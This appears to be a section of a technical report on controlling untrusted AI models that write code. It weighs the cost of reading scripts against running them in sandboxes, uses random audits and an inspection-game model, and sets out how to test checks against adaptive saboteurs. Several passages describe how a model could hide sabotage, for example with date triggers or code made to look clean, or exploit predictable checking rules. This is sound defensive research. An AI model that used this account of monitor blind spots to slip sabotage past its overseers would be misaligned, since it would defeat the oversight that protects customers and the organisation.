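Organisations also need to decide what happens when a review doesn't finish. Cloudflare stops its reviewing agents after 25 minutes. Anthropic's review service doesn't block a change when a run fails, and it skips reviews once a customer reaches its monthly spending cap. These are sensible defaults for a tool that helps developers find bugs. If the code comes from an untrusted model, the organisation should hold the change until a review succeeds, even if that causes a delay.

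### What a sandbox run costs

The time for a sandbox check depends on the number of runs and on what each run involves:

total time = runs × (start-up + set-up + run time × (1 + slowdown) + trace reading)

This assumes that the runs happen one after another. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but leaves the computing bill about the same.

#### Start-up and set-up

Creating an empty sandbox is quick. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured about 0.32 seconds for one that uses gVisor, the substitute kernel described earlier. Installing the software a script needs can take much longer. In one test, a sandbox took 17.4 seconds to become ready because its software wasn't yet on the machine. Downloading and unpacking one part of that software took 15 of those seconds.

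They also ran 1,535 data-science scripts with several methods of preparing the sandbox. The totals give these averages per script.

| How the sandbox gets its software | Time until ready | Time including the run |
|---|---|---|
| Installs it for each script | 17.1 s | 23.1 s |
| Loads it from a large shared image | 4.9 s | 11.1 s |
| Restores a snapshot with common packages already in memory | 0.8 s | 6.9 s |

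The scripts took about six seconds to run. Preparation took almost three quarters of the total time when the sandbox installed everything, but about a tenth when it used snapshots. Preparation averaged 1.9 seconds for scripts from a different source, which needed packages the snapshots sometimes lacked. An organisation with slow sandbox runs should therefore first check whether it is reinstalling the same software every time.

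#### The price of computing

Sandbox time is cheap to rent. E2B's *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?* explains that the company charges by the second for the processors and memory a customer reserves, even if the code doesn't use them. In August 2026, the rates were $0.0504 an hour per virtual processor and $0.0162 an hour per gibibyte of memory. The default sandbox, with two virtual processors and half a gibibyte of memory, therefore costs about 11 cents an hour, or just under one cent for five minutes.

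Other providers charge similarly small amounts. ComputeSDK, which sells access to several of them, lists runs of a full developer workload that took roughly 65 to 96 seconds and cost between 0.6 and 3.3 cents.

#### Slowdown from recording

Instrumentation can easily double a program's running time. Dambra and colleagues ran 1,000 malicious Windows programs with and without it, and found that it increased running time by 125% on average, with a median of 106% and a range of 26% to 206%. Küchler and colleagues had found that malware runs little new code after two minutes. A 125% increase turns two minutes into four and a half, so Dambra and colleagues let each program run for up to five.

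Their tool monitored programs closely and also countered tricks that malware uses to avoid analysis. DySec records only system calls, from inside the kernel, which should slow most scripts less because the recorder runs only during those calls.

#### Repeated runs and reading the traces

Running the backup script three times, as in the earlier comparison of its sabotaged versions, takes 7.6 minutes and costs about 1.4 cents at E2B's default rate. Each run needs 17 seconds of preparation, and then the script runs for 135 seconds with recording on, compared with a minute without it.

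A person or a program then has to judge the traces. The highest price that Du and colleagues measured for judging a warning was 12 cents. If a language model judges each trace at that price, the three traces cost 36 cents, which is 96% of the total cost of running the code and reading the traces. A long trace could cost more to read than a warning, which would raise that share.

Running the code with the clock set to each day of a 31-day month would cost about 14 cents in computing and take about two and a half minutes if the runs happen in parallel. Having a model read all 31 traces would cost $3.72, so it makes sense to have an ordinary program compare them first and send the model only those that differ.

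These prices exclude the cost of preparing a realistic test. Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends 40 hours creating the invented customers and the stand-in servers. That $4,000 adds 40 cents to each run if the company uses the environment 10,000 times, but $400 if it runs only ten tests there. Sandbox runs are cheap for jobs that resemble one another, such as backups, but can be very expensive for a one-off script with unusual requirements.

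### How much delay 60 commands add

Suppose a shell agent needs 60 commands to finish a task and has to wait for a check before issuing each new one. If a language model takes 5 seconds to read each command, the checks add 5 minutes. If the checker instead runs each command in a new sandbox, taking 18 seconds, about as long as Packj's run, the checks add 18 minutes. Doing both in turn adds 23 minutes. The sandbox time costs about 3 cents at E2B's default rate, so the main drawback of running the commands is the delay.

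A shell agent doesn't need a new sandbox for each command, though. With Caper, the tool described earlier, the agent keeps the effects of each approved command, so the check's added delay doesn't include the command's running time, only the time to save the state, judge the effects and, if necessary, restore the state.

The time to save the state depends on the method. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, copying a 250-megabyte project folder increased a command's running time from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds. The paper reports this as a 14.5% increase, but those times give 39%.

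*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured faster methods on agents fixing bugs in software projects. E2B's software, running on the researchers' own machines, took 1.07 seconds to save the state and 0.42 seconds to restore it. DeltaBox took about 0.01 seconds to save and 0.002 seconds to restore.

DeltaBox is faster because it saves only what has changed. The average step changed 12% of the agent's memory and 0.005% of its files. DeltaBox also saves while the agent's language model is generating the next command, so the agent doesn't have to wait. After each rollback, a system that saved only the files would have to restart the agent and repeat its earlier commands, which took 14.2 seconds in the same tests.

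Over 60 commands, saving the state would add 109 seconds with a full copy of the folder, 64 seconds with E2B and less than a second with DeltaBox. If a language model takes 5 seconds to judge each command's effects, the whole check adds 5 to 7 minutes. For an agent that already works in a sandbox, running and judging each command can therefore be almost as fast as only reading it.

### What 10,000 changes a day cost

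For a team that makes 10,000 changes a day, reviewing each change once would cost $11,900 a day at Cloudflare's average price and $200,000 at $20, the middle of Anthropic's range. At 2.7 reviews per change, the daily cost would be about $32,000 or $540,000. Running each change for five minutes in E2B's default sandbox would cost about $90 a day, plus $1,200 if a language model read every trace at 12 cents each. The team would also have to pay to build the test environments.

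The cost of each additional catch matters more than the daily bill. Neither company has published recall figures, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 changes are sabotaged, and that the $1.19 review catches eight of them while the $20 review catches all ten. The $20 review costs $188,100 more in total and catches two more sabotaged changes, which is about $94,000 per additional catch. That would be worth paying if one missed change could expose every customer's records, but not if it could only spoil a test report.

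### What false alarms cost

None of these totals includes the time people spend investigating flagged code. According to Du and colleagues, developers at Tencent spend 10 to 20 minutes on each warning from the company's bug-finding tool, and a second person checks any warning that the first considers false. Of the 433 warnings in the study, 328 were false alarms.

A false alarm that takes a developer 15 minutes to check costs $25 at $100 an hour, as much as 21 of Cloudflare's average reviews. If a check wrongly flagged 5% of the 10,000 daily changes, developers would spend 125 hours a day on about 500 false alarms. That would cost $12,500, slightly more than Cloudflare-style reviews of all 10,000 changes.

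Each percentage point of false alarms adds an average of 25 cents to the cost of checking an honest change. A slightly more expensive review can therefore pay for itself by raising fewer false alarms, but replacing a $1.19 review with a $20 one would have to lower the false positive rate by 75 percentage points to do so. A good cheap review has a false positive rate well below 75%, so the team would have to justify the higher price by the additional sabotage it expects to catch.

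Having a language model examine the alarms before people do is much cheaper. In the Tencent study, methods that combined a language model with program analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms while keeping most of the real bugs. At no more than 12 cents an alarm, filtering the 500 daily false alarms would cost up to $60. People would then have 10 to 30 false alarms left to examine, which would take 2.5 to 7.5 hours instead of 125.

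The same results may not hold for sabotage. The study covered three types of accidental bug, each with a fairly precise definition, such as dividing by zero. There is no similarly precise test for whether a backup script has a good reason to contact an outside host. If the filter gets this wrong and discards a real warning, the organisation loses a catch that it has already paid for.

Investigations also take less time when a tool shows people where to look. Guo and colleagues' experts checked only the places that two scanners had flagged, and spent a total of about 287 hours on 7,787 suspected npm packages, or just over two minutes each. Subtle sabotage would probably take at least as long to investigate as the warnings at Tencent.

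The delay can be much longer than the investigation itself, because a flagged command has to wait until someone is available to review it. If an agent's command is flagged at two in the morning, the agent may do nothing until the office opens.

### Check the whole script where possible

Checking larger units reduces most of these costs. Suppose the 60 commands are all in one script, preparing a sandbox takes 17 seconds, and each command then runs for one second. The table compares 60 separate checks with a single check of the script, using Cloudflare's median time for the script review. It assumes a 5% false positive rate in both cases and 15 minutes of human time per alarm.

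| | 60 separate checks | One check of the script |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 5 minutes | 3 minutes 39 seconds |
| Running in new sandboxes | 18 minutes | 1 minute 17 seconds |
| Expected false alarms | 3 | 0.05 |
| Human time on false alarms | 45 minutes | 45 seconds |

The biggest saving is in the cost of human time, which falls from $75 to $1.25 per script. The false positive rate could well be higher than 5%, because a script is harder to judge than a single command. But even a checker that flagged every script would raise one alarm per script instead of three.

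A shell agent can't submit all its commands in advance, but the organisation can let it finish the task on a copy and check everything once before keeping the changes. If the task takes 30 minutes and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of honest tasks, the lost work averages 1.5 minutes per task, less than the 5 minutes it takes to read every command separately. This works only if the copy can't affect anything outside it.

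## How to divide a limited budget between reading and running

Most organisations can afford to read every script with pattern rules or a cheap language model. They then have to choose which scripts are worth the extra cost of a sandbox run.

### When a run is worth its cost

Suppose that after reading a script, the checker believes it has a probability p of being sabotaged, and would otherwise let it through. A sandbox run is worth its cost when

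p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × f × A

Here r is the sandbox's recall, L is the loss that catching the sabotage would avert, c is the cost of the run, f is the sandbox's false positive rate, and A is the cost of a false alarm. The left side is the loss that the run prevents on average, and the right side is the price of the run plus the average cost of false alarms. With some rearranging, a run pays for itself when

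p > (c + f × A) / (r × L + f × A)

For example, suppose a run costs 40 cents including the reading of its trace, the sandbox has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 3%, and each false alarm costs $25 to investigate. If the sabotage would do $100,000 of damage, a run is worthwhile when p is above about 1 in 61,000. If it would do only $500 of damage, p has to be above about 1 in 300. False alarms add an average of 75 cents to the cost of each run, bringing it to $1.15, so a more accurate sandbox would lower these thresholds more than a cheaper one.

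The result of the reading determines p. In the earlier base-rate example, with 80% recall, 5% false positives and one sabotaged script in 1,000, a flagged script has a 1.6% chance of being sabotaged and a cleared one has a 0.02% chance. With $500 at stake, the organisation should run the flagged scripts and skip the cleared ones. With $100,000 at stake, it should run both groups if it can.

A company also needs to correct a detector's score for the base rate before using it as p. If it trained the detector on equal numbers of clean and sabotaged scripts, a 99% score means odds of 99 to 1 that a script is sabotaged. If only one real script in 1,000 is sabotaged, the odds are 999 times lower, or about 1 to 10, and p is 9%.

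The run is also only worth doing if its result could change the decision. If p is 90% after reading, a clean run with the error rates above would lower it only to about 74%, and the checker should still block the script. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) similarly recommends sending any security alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more straight to an analyst, without waiting up to six seconds for a language model's assessment.

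### Which scripts to run first

Often the budget doesn't cover every run that would pay for itself. The checker can then calculate the benefit per dollar for each script,

(p × r × L − (1 − p) × f × A) / c

and work down the list from the highest value until the money runs out. Subtracting the cost of the run from the benefit would lower every value by exactly 1, so the order would stay the same.

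Dividing the benefit of running each script by its cost can change which script comes first. Suppose script X has a 2% chance of being sabotaged, could do $10,000 of damage and costs 40 cents to run. Script Y has a 0.5% chance, could do $200,000 of damage and needs an elaborate test that costs $4. With the same error rates as before, running X is worth about $139 and running Y about $699. But $4 would pay for running ten scripts like X, with a total benefit of about $1,390, so scripts like X should come first.

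The cost c should measure whatever is scarce. For many organisations that will be the time of the people who build tests and investigate flags, because computing is cheap. In that case, the checker should rank scripts by benefit per minute of human time.

### An example with 10,000 scripts

Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 scripts, 10 of them sabotaged, and has the budget to run 1,000 of them in a sandbox. Assume for now that the sandbox catches 70% of the sabotaged scripts in any group it runs. If the organisation chooses the 1,000 scripts at random, on average they include one sabotaged script and the sandbox catches 0.7.

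If a reader with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate checks everything first, it flags 8 sabotaged scripts and about 500 honest ones. Running the flagged scripts catches 5.6 sabotaged ones, eight times as many as the random runs, with about half as many runs.

However, the model might write its sabotage to look clean. If that lowers the reader's recall to 20%, the reader flags 2 sabotaged scripts and the same 500 honest ones, and the sandbox catches 1.4. The total number of flags falls only from 508 to 502, so the organisation would hardly notice the drop in recall from that total.

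In both cases, almost 500 runs are left over. Using them on randomly chosen cleared scripts adds 0.07 catches if the reader's recall is 80%, and 0.29 if it is 20%. Making the reader more sensitive may add more. If it flagged just under 10% of honest scripts and its recall rose to 86%, the 1,000 runs would yield about 6 catches. But that requires a reader that is good at spotting this model's sabotage, which random runs don't.

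So far, the organisation blocks a script only if the sandbox flags it, so 2.4 of the 8 sabotaged scripts that the better reader flagged still get through. It could instead block any script that either check flags. Scripts that the reader flagged would then need no sandbox run, and all 1,000 runs could go to scripts that the reader cleared. The table compares these policies, assuming a 3% false positive rate for the sandbox.

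| Policy | Caught at 80% reading recall | Caught at 20% reading recall | Honest scripts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1,000 scripts at random | 0.7 | 0.7 | 30 |
| Run only the scripts the reader flags | 5.6 | 1.4 | 15 |
| Run the flagged scripts, then others at random | 5.7 | 1.7 | 30 |
| Block on either flag, and run only cleared scripts | 8.1 | 2.6 | 530 |

Blocking on either flag catches about 2.5 more sabotaged scripts than the policy above it if the reader is good, and 0.9 more if it is poor. It also blocks 500 more honest scripts, which would cost $12,500 to investigate at $25 each. Each additional catch therefore costs about $5,000 with the good reader and $14,000 with the poor one. Both prices are reasonable for protecting a customer database but too high for protecting a test report.

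Reading first can also be worse than choosing at random. If sabotaged scripts looked cleaner than honest ones and the reader flagged no sabotaged scripts, the organisation would waste half its runs on honest scripts. The other half, used on scripts chosen at random, would catch only 0.37. Reading first does as well as choosing at random when the reader flags sabotaged and honest scripts at the same rate, here 5%.

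#### How real readers would fill the queue

*TRIAGE-CPG* (Sava, Küchler and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a similar first pass. Eight models each judged 600 Windows programs, half of them malicious, after reading about 40 of the roughly 1,000 functions in an average program. The models could clear a program, flag it as malicious, or mark it as suspicious and in need of deeper analysis.

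Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged or escalated 77% of the malicious programs and 6% of the harmless ones, rates close to those of the better reader in the example. At those rates, it would send about 640 of the 10,000 scripts to the sandbox, well within the budget of 1,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged or escalated 97% of the malicious programs but also 67% of the harmless ones. It would send about 6,700 scripts, and the organisation would need another way to choose which 1,000 to run.

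DeepSeek's "suspicious" verdict was no help in choosing programs, because only 44% of those it marked as suspicious were malicious, compared with 50% of the whole set. Of the programs Gemini 3.1 Pro marked as suspicious, 84% were malicious. But if only one program in 1,000 were malicious, about 99.5% of the programs Gemini marked as suspicious would be harmless at the same error rates. The test also left out programs on which antivirus tools disagreed, so real cases could be harder.

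### Sandbox recall on what reading left undecided

The example assumed that the sandbox has the same recall whatever the reader found, but the two checks may catch the same scripts. Suppose seven of the ten sabotaged scripts openly copy data to an outside host, like version A of the backup script, and three have a date trigger, like version C. Running each script once on the fifteenth of the month would catch those seven, a recall of 70%. The sandbox's recall on the remaining sabotaged scripts would be 0% if reading had already blocked those seven, and 100% if reading had blocked only the three with date triggers. So r in the formula has to be the sandbox's recall on the scripts still undecided after reading.

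Undecided cases are often the hardest. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (Iqbal, Asif and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first examines a file's static features. It runs the file in a sandbox only if those features are inconclusive, and examines the computer's memory only if the result is still inconclusive. The table shows its results on 12,439 files, about half of them ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment).

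| Evidence used | Share of files | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Static only | 58.0% | 99.0% |
| Static and sandbox | 35.8% | 94.9% |
| Static, sandbox and memory | 6.2% | 43.9% |

The system spent the most on the last group and got more than half of it wrong, almost always by missing ransomware. This was partly because the memory check was poor, detecting almost no ransomware when used alone. But the organisation would be wrong to expect an expensive final check to perform as well on the files left over from earlier checks as on an ordinary mix of files.

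Later stages may be better at removing false alarms than at finding what earlier stages missed. In *TRIAGE-CPG*, a fixed formula chose the first functions for the model to read, and the model could then explore others. Across nine versions of the system, exploring corrected the verdict on 30 harmless programs and made it wrong on 11. For malicious programs, it corrected 9 verdicts and made 18 wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Sava and colleagues explain that if the first functions show nothing suspicious, the model has nothing to guide its search, so they recommend a sensitive first stage, although a budget limits how sensitive it can be.

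There are also cases where running should do better on the programs left over after reading. An average of 61% of the malware that the models marked as suspicious was inside a packer, protector or installer, which can hide a program's real code from a reader, compared with 29% of all the malware in the test. Many such programs have to unpack themselves to run, so a sandbox could reveal what the reader couldn't see.

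### Set the threshold by how many flags people can review

A company can usually adjust how suspicious a script must look before the reader flags it. The best setting depends on how many scripts there are and how much time people have to review the flags. *One Detector Fits All* gives a real example with the PyPI detector described earlier, which screened 91,949 packages in 37 days in 2025, including 216 known malicious ones. The table shows the results at four settings, with review times based on the study's estimate of one minute per alert.

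| False positive setting | Malicious packages caught | False alarms | All alerts per day | Review time per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92 (43%) | 81 | 5 | 33 minutes |
| 1% | 180 (83%) | 781 | 26 | 3 hours |
| 10% | 196 (91%) | 9,152 | 253 | 29 hours |
| 30% | 208 (96%) | 27,478 | 748 | 87 hours |

PyPI's maintainers have about 20 minutes a week to review alerts, so the researchers chose a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, even though the detector then missed more than half of the malicious packages. Their estimate of 15 minutes of review a week counts only false alarms. Including correct alerts raises it to 33 minutes, which is more time than the maintainers have.

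With more time to review alarms, 1% would be a much better setting than 0.1%. It catches 88 more malicious packages and adds 700 false alarms, or 8 for each additional catch. Moving from 1% to 10% catches only 16 more and adds 8,371 false alarms, or 523 for each. At one minute per alarm, each additional catch takes 8 minutes of review when moving to 1% and almost 9 hours when moving from 1% to 10%.

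A scanner can be useless if it produces more alerts than people can review. PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and abandoned it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites false positive rates of 15% to 30% for existing PyPI tools and more than 4,000 false alerts a week. Reviewing those alerts at one minute each would take about 67 hours a week.

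The same detector could be much more sensitive at a large software company, because it had far fewer releases to check. The company used 584 outside Python packages, which had 1,596 releases during the 37 days. At the 10% setting, the detector raised 46 false alarms, or 1.24 a day. That is only 2.9% of the releases, presumably because established packages look less suspicious than the average upload to PyPI. Even the 30% setting would have raised only 3.5 false alarms a day. But the study couldn't measure recall at the company, because none of the releases was known to be malicious. The 91% recall at this setting comes from the PyPI data, and attacks on established packages might be harder to detect.

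An organisation can calculate what share of scripts the reader can flag by dividing the number of flags it can handle by the number of scripts it receives. If people have ten hours a day to review flags and each takes 15 minutes, they can handle 40 a day. If every flag goes to a person and 10,000 scripts arrive each day, the reader can flag only 0.4%. If flags go instead to a sandbox that can run 1,000 scripts a day, the reader can flag up to 10%. At a false positive rate of 3%, the sandbox would pass on about 30 false alarms a day along with its catches, and people would have time to examine both.

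### How malware analysts choose what to run

Antivirus companies have long had to choose which programs to run. *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti) reports that one company can collect more than a million new files a day, very few of which interest a human expert. Running each file for two minutes would keep about 1,400 machines busy around the clock.

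One solution is to reserve slow analysis for the files most likely to be malicious. *McBoost* (Perdisci, Lanzi and Lee) uses a classifier that checks whether a program is packed, unpacks it by running it if necessary, and then classifies the code as malicious or benign. In a test on 7,844 programs, this could reduce the total analysis time to 13.4% of the time needed to analyse them all. It classified 87.3% of the programs correctly.

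The most suspicious file isn't always the most useful one to run. *ForeCast* (Neugschwandtner, Milani Comparetti and colleagues, 2011) selected the files predicted to provide the most valuable information, using a scoring rule that depended on what the analysts wanted to learn. Earlier systems had chosen files at random or tried to avoid running disguised copies of the same malware twice. For an organisation checking a model's scripts, the equivalent score is the loss that a check averts.

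Skipping near-copies is sensible for analysts studying new malware, but dangerous for a checker looking for sabotage. Version C of the backup script differs from the honest version by a single branch, so a similarity check could easily match it to a script that already passed. The checker should reuse an earlier result only if the script and everything it executes have the same hashes as before, and the test conditions still match those on the real machine.

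#### What cheap early decisions save and what they risk

Modern malware detectors often work as cascades, in which each stage classifies the easy cases and passes the rest to a slower stage. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a three-stage cascade in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. The first stage compares a program with known malware and known harmless files. The second uses a model to classify the program by its static features, which take about 0.26 seconds to extract. The third runs the program in an emulator (software that imitates Windows), which takes about 8.1 seconds.

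In the basic version, the static model could flag a program as malicious but couldn't clear one, so harmless programs usually went on to the emulator and the average check took at least four seconds. Adding a second threshold, below which the static model cleared a program, made most versions about ten times faster. The version that was quickest to train still caught about 96% of the malware, with a false positive rate of about 1%.

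The second threshold also made the cascade easier to fool, because malware that looked harmless enough to the static model never reached the emulator. When Ponte and colleagues tested the designs on disguised malware, the basic version was the most robust. However, the emulator was the weakest part of the system and added little protection even when programs reached it, so sending more scripts to a poor sandbox isn't a complete solution.

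The ransomware cascade also gave up some recall to reduce cost. In a model that assigned each kind of evidence a fixed number of cost units, the cascade cost 44% less than using all three kinds on every file. The best policy in the test used static and sandbox evidence on every file and never examined the memory. It cost about 50% more than the cascade but missed 7% of the ransomware instead of 12%.

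Iqbal and colleagues also tried adding a language model to review the difficult cases. This caught 330 more ransomware files and raised 320 more false alarms, a reasonable tradeoff when half the files are ransomware. Among 10,000 scripts with 10 sabotaged, the same change in error rates would catch about 0.5 more sabotaged scripts on average and raise 515 more false alarms. Adding the model also increased the average decision time from 0.1 to 6.6 seconds.

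### Why some checks should be random

A fixed rule for choosing what to run works badly against an author who can guess it. If the company runs only the scripts that its reader flags, the author can concentrate on fooling the reader. If it runs only large changes, much as Cloudflare gives small ones a cheaper review, the author can keep the sabotage short. Keeping the rule secret helps only until the author learns it. In one test by Ponte and colleagues, the first stage stopped about 75% of disguised malware when its authors didn't know the detection rules and about 25% when they did. Random selection gives the author no rule to learn and gives every script some chance of being run.

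Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game, a type of model they developed in the 1960s for arms-control inspections. Suppose the author gains G if its sabotage gets through, loses P if the checker catches it, and gets nothing for honest work. If the checker runs a share q of the scripts, the sandbox catches each attempt with probability q × r. The average value of an attempt to the author is

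(1 − q × r) × G − q × r × P

Sabotage stops being worthwhile for the author when q × r is greater than G / (G + P), where q is the share of scripts the checker runs, r is the recall, G is the author's gain from success, and P is its loss from being caught. If the loss is nine times the gain, the checker has to catch more than 10% of attempts. With a recall of 70%, that means running just over 14% of scripts. If the gain and loss are equal, it means running about 71%. If the loss is less than about 43% of the gain, running every script isn't enough to deter the author.

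Neither side does well with a predictable choice. If the checker never runs anything, the author always gains from sabotage. If the checker runs everything and the author responds by behaving honestly, the runs find nothing and begin to seem a waste of money. In the game's equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, both choose at random. The checker runs just enough scripts to make sabotage and honest work equally attractive to the author, who sabotages at the rate where a run's expected benefit equals its cost. This sabotage rate is the threshold for p in the decision rule, about one script in 61,000 when the damage would be $100,000.

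It is unclear how well this describes an AI model, because nobody knows what a model would gain from sabotage or lose by being withdrawn from use, and it might not weigh the consequences at all. But random runs can catch sabotage even if they don't deter it.

Spare runs on scripts the reader has cleared also test how well the reader catches sabotage. Suppose the organisation in the example receives 10,000 scripts a day and uses its spare runs this way. The runs would turn up missed sabotage about once every two weeks if the reader caught 80% of sabotage, and about once every three or four days if it caught 20%. The number of scripts the reader flagged would be nearly the same in both cases.

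To keep the selection unpredictable, the checker should make it after the model submits the final script, using random numbers that the model can't see or influence. Every script should have some chance of selection, even if the reader cleared it, and scripts that could do more damage should have a higher chance.

### Irreversible actions need a check every time

Random checks work best against an author who has to try many times. Suppose the organisation runs 10% of scripts and the sandbox has a recall of 70%, so it has a 7% chance of catching each attempt. The chance that it catches at least one of 20 attempts is

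1 − 0.93^20 = 77%

But the first catch comes on average at about the 14th attempt (1 / 0.07), after about 13 have succeeded. This may be acceptable if each successful attempt does only minor damage that the organisation can repair. After the first catch, the organisation should stop using the model and check all the scripts it accepted earlier, so it should keep a copy of each one.

The 77% also depends on the attempts being independent, an assumption that may be as wrong here as it was for repeated runs on the same date. If the sandbox always detects 70% of methods and never the other 30%, and the author uses one method for all 20 attempts, the chance of at least one catch falls to 61%.

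An action that nobody can undo, such as sending out customer records or deleting the only copy of a database, only has to succeed once to cause lasting harm. Running 10% of the scripts that can take such actions would miss the first attempt 93% of the time. Running all of them would still miss it 30% of the time, which is too often to rely on the sandbox alone. The organisation should read and run every script that can take an irreversible action, and block it if either check raises a credible concern. It should also remove the opportunity where it can, for example by keeping a second copy of the database that the script can't delete.

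The nightly backup script belongs in this group because it handles every customer record and a leak can't be undone. The company should both read and run each new version before using it. New versions are probably rare, so this would use very little of the audit budget.

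## How to test which check works better at equal cost

Studies of reading and studies of running mostly use different code, reviewers and budgets, so an organisation can't choose between the two checks by comparing their published scores. It has to try both on the same submissions. Shell-agent control evaluations have the same basic design. A model works on ordinary command-line tasks, in some runs with a hidden harmful aim as well, and researchers score each check on how much harm it stops and how much honest work it preserves. A fair comparison of reading and running also has to give both checks the same budget and hold them to the same false positive rate.

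### Build matched submissions

The team running the test starts with tasks like the organisation's own, such as backups, log clean-ups and software installations. For each task, the team prepares an honest submission and a sabotaged one that differ as little as possible, as the honest backup script and version C do. A check then can't score well by reacting to features that both submissions contain.

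Matching also stops a check from succeeding for irrelevant reasons. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, trained a malware detector called DREBIN on harmless Android apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores. Its recall was 96.4%, but fell to 84.6% when the malicious apps also came from Google Play. Google Play's web address was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned which store an app came from. A sabotage test would have the same flaw if the honest scripts came from a company's archive and the sabotaged ones from a new AI model.

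Before applying any check, the team should run each submission on a stand-in for the real machine, with the trigger condition met, to confirm that the honest scripts do their job and the sabotaged ones do harm. Some cases will be doubtful, as in the npm benchmark. The team should investigate these instead of discarding them, because doubtful cases are often the hardest and removing them makes every check look better.

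### Give four arms the same budget

An arm is one of the checking methods under comparison. Four are enough to cover the main choices.

| Arm | What the reviewer receives | What spare money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | The request, the script and everything it will execute | A longer reading or a second one |
| Run only | The request and the traces, without the script's text | More runs, with other dates and inputs |
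| Read, then run | The text of every script, then traces for some of them | Runs of more scripts |
| Reviewer's choice | The text, and a sandbox to use at any point | Whatever the reviewer decides |

An arm that lets everything through is worth adding, to measure how much harm and finished work to expect without a check. A cheap baseline such as pattern rules is also useful. When Arp and colleagues re-examined a neural network for finding vulnerable code, a simple linear classifier outperformed it on the same dataset.

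The budget needs to limit both money and delay. Otherwise, testers in the run-only arm could take as long as they liked and simulate a year of backups for every script, or those in the read-only arm could spend enough to hire a hundred reviewers at once. The money limit should cover tokens, computing, human time and a share of the cost of building the sandbox, because leaving out the sandbox would favour the arms that run code.

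The budget should cap each arm's total spending, not its spending per script, because the advantage of reading first is that money saved on some scripts can be spent on others, following the allocation rule described earlier.

However, a test set that is half sabotage makes this arm look more expensive than it would be in real use. Suppose reading a script costs 5 cents, a run costs 40 cents, and the reader sends 80% of sabotaged scripts and 5% of honest ones to the sandbox. The average cost is 22 cents per script on the half-sabotaged set, but 7 cents if only one script in 1,000 is sabotaged. A team that matched budgets on the test set would therefore leave about 15 cents per script of this arm's budget unspent in real use. Matching the arms on their average cost for honest scripts is better, because nearly all scripts in real use will be honest.

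### Fix the false positive rate in advance

An arm that flags more submissions of every kind will have higher recall, even if it is no better at telling malicious submissions from honest ones. So each arm should give every submission a suspicion score, and the team should set each arm's cut-off so that all arms flag the same share of honest submissions, perhaps 1%. The arm that reads first needs two cut-offs, one for sending a script to the sandbox and one for blocking it.

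The team has to choose the cut-offs on a separate set of submissions and then keep them fixed. Arp and colleagues warn that tuning a cut-off on the test data produces results that the system may not repeat in practice. The rates on the test set will then differ slightly between arms, so the report should give the actual rates, along with recall at a few nearby cut-offs.

When a check judges commands one at a time, the team should also compare how many honest tasks the agent completes correctly with and without the check. If each honest command has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, only about 55% of honest 60-command tasks will finish without a false block.

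### Tell the saboteur which check it faces

If whoever writes the sabotage doesn't know how the organisation will check it, the test measures how well each check catches careless sabotage. Arp and colleagues recommend assuming an adversary who knows the system and looks for its weaknesses. They found that more than half of 30 leading security papers at least partly failed to use a suitable model of the attacker. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) likewise treats adaptive adversaries as necessary for a meaningful test when the detection model is itself a target.

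A single shared set of submissions won't suit every arm if the saboteur tailors its code to the check it faces, because sabotage written to get past a reader will differ from sabotage written to get past a sandbox. The test can instead use a separate batch written against each arm, all for the same tasks, and have every arm judge every batch. An arm's main score is its recall on the batch written against it. Its recall on the other batches shows how much it relies on the saboteur not knowing which check it will face. If the read-only arm catches 80% of the sabotage aimed at the sandbox but 45% of the sabotage aimed at readers, the organisation should plan on that arm catching 45%.

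The saboteur should get the same number of attempts and the same amount of feedback in every arm of the test. Otherwise, one check could look better only because the saboteur had fewer attempts or less feedback against it.

### Separate harm prevented from harm noticed

A check prevents harm if it blocks the script before the harmful effect reaches the real machine. If the alert comes after customer records have leaked, the check has only detected the harm. Detection is still valuable, because the company can change passwords, warn customers and stop using the model, but counting prevented and detected harms together would hide a large difference between the checks being compared. A slow sandbox could have excellent recall and still prevent little harm if the delay limit expires before it finishes.

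The team should decide which score applies by looking at what happened on the stand-in machine. If the harmful effect occurred there, the check didn't prevent it, regardless of any alert. The team should also report harm that the company can repair, such as a deleted file that has a backup, separately from harm it can't.

One sabotaged script should count as one catch even if the check raises ten alerts about it. Research on fuzzing shows how much the unit of counting matters. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) traced all but a small number of 57,142 crash-causing inputs for one program to nine bug fixes. By the usual automated count, the fuzzer AFLFast had found significantly more "unique" crashes than its rival AFL, but the difference in actual bugs was much smaller and not statistically significant.

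### Find out what changed the verdict

If the read-then-run arm catches more sabotage than the read-only arm, the trace may have helped, but the reviewer also had more tokens to think with and a second look at the script. If the read-then-run arm also used a stronger model, we couldn't tell which of these differences caused the improvement.

The version of a model can matter as much as its name. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) repeated an experiment on detecting hate speech with three versions from OpenAI's GPT-4 series and found recalls of 82.1%, 61.5% and 41.0%. Gaps like these would be large enough to hide a ten-point difference between reading and running. All the arms should use the same version, and the team should interleave their runs in case the provider changes something during the test.

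A prompt written for reviewing code may work poorly for reviewing traces, so each arm of the test should have its own prompt, and each prompt should get the same effort to improve it.

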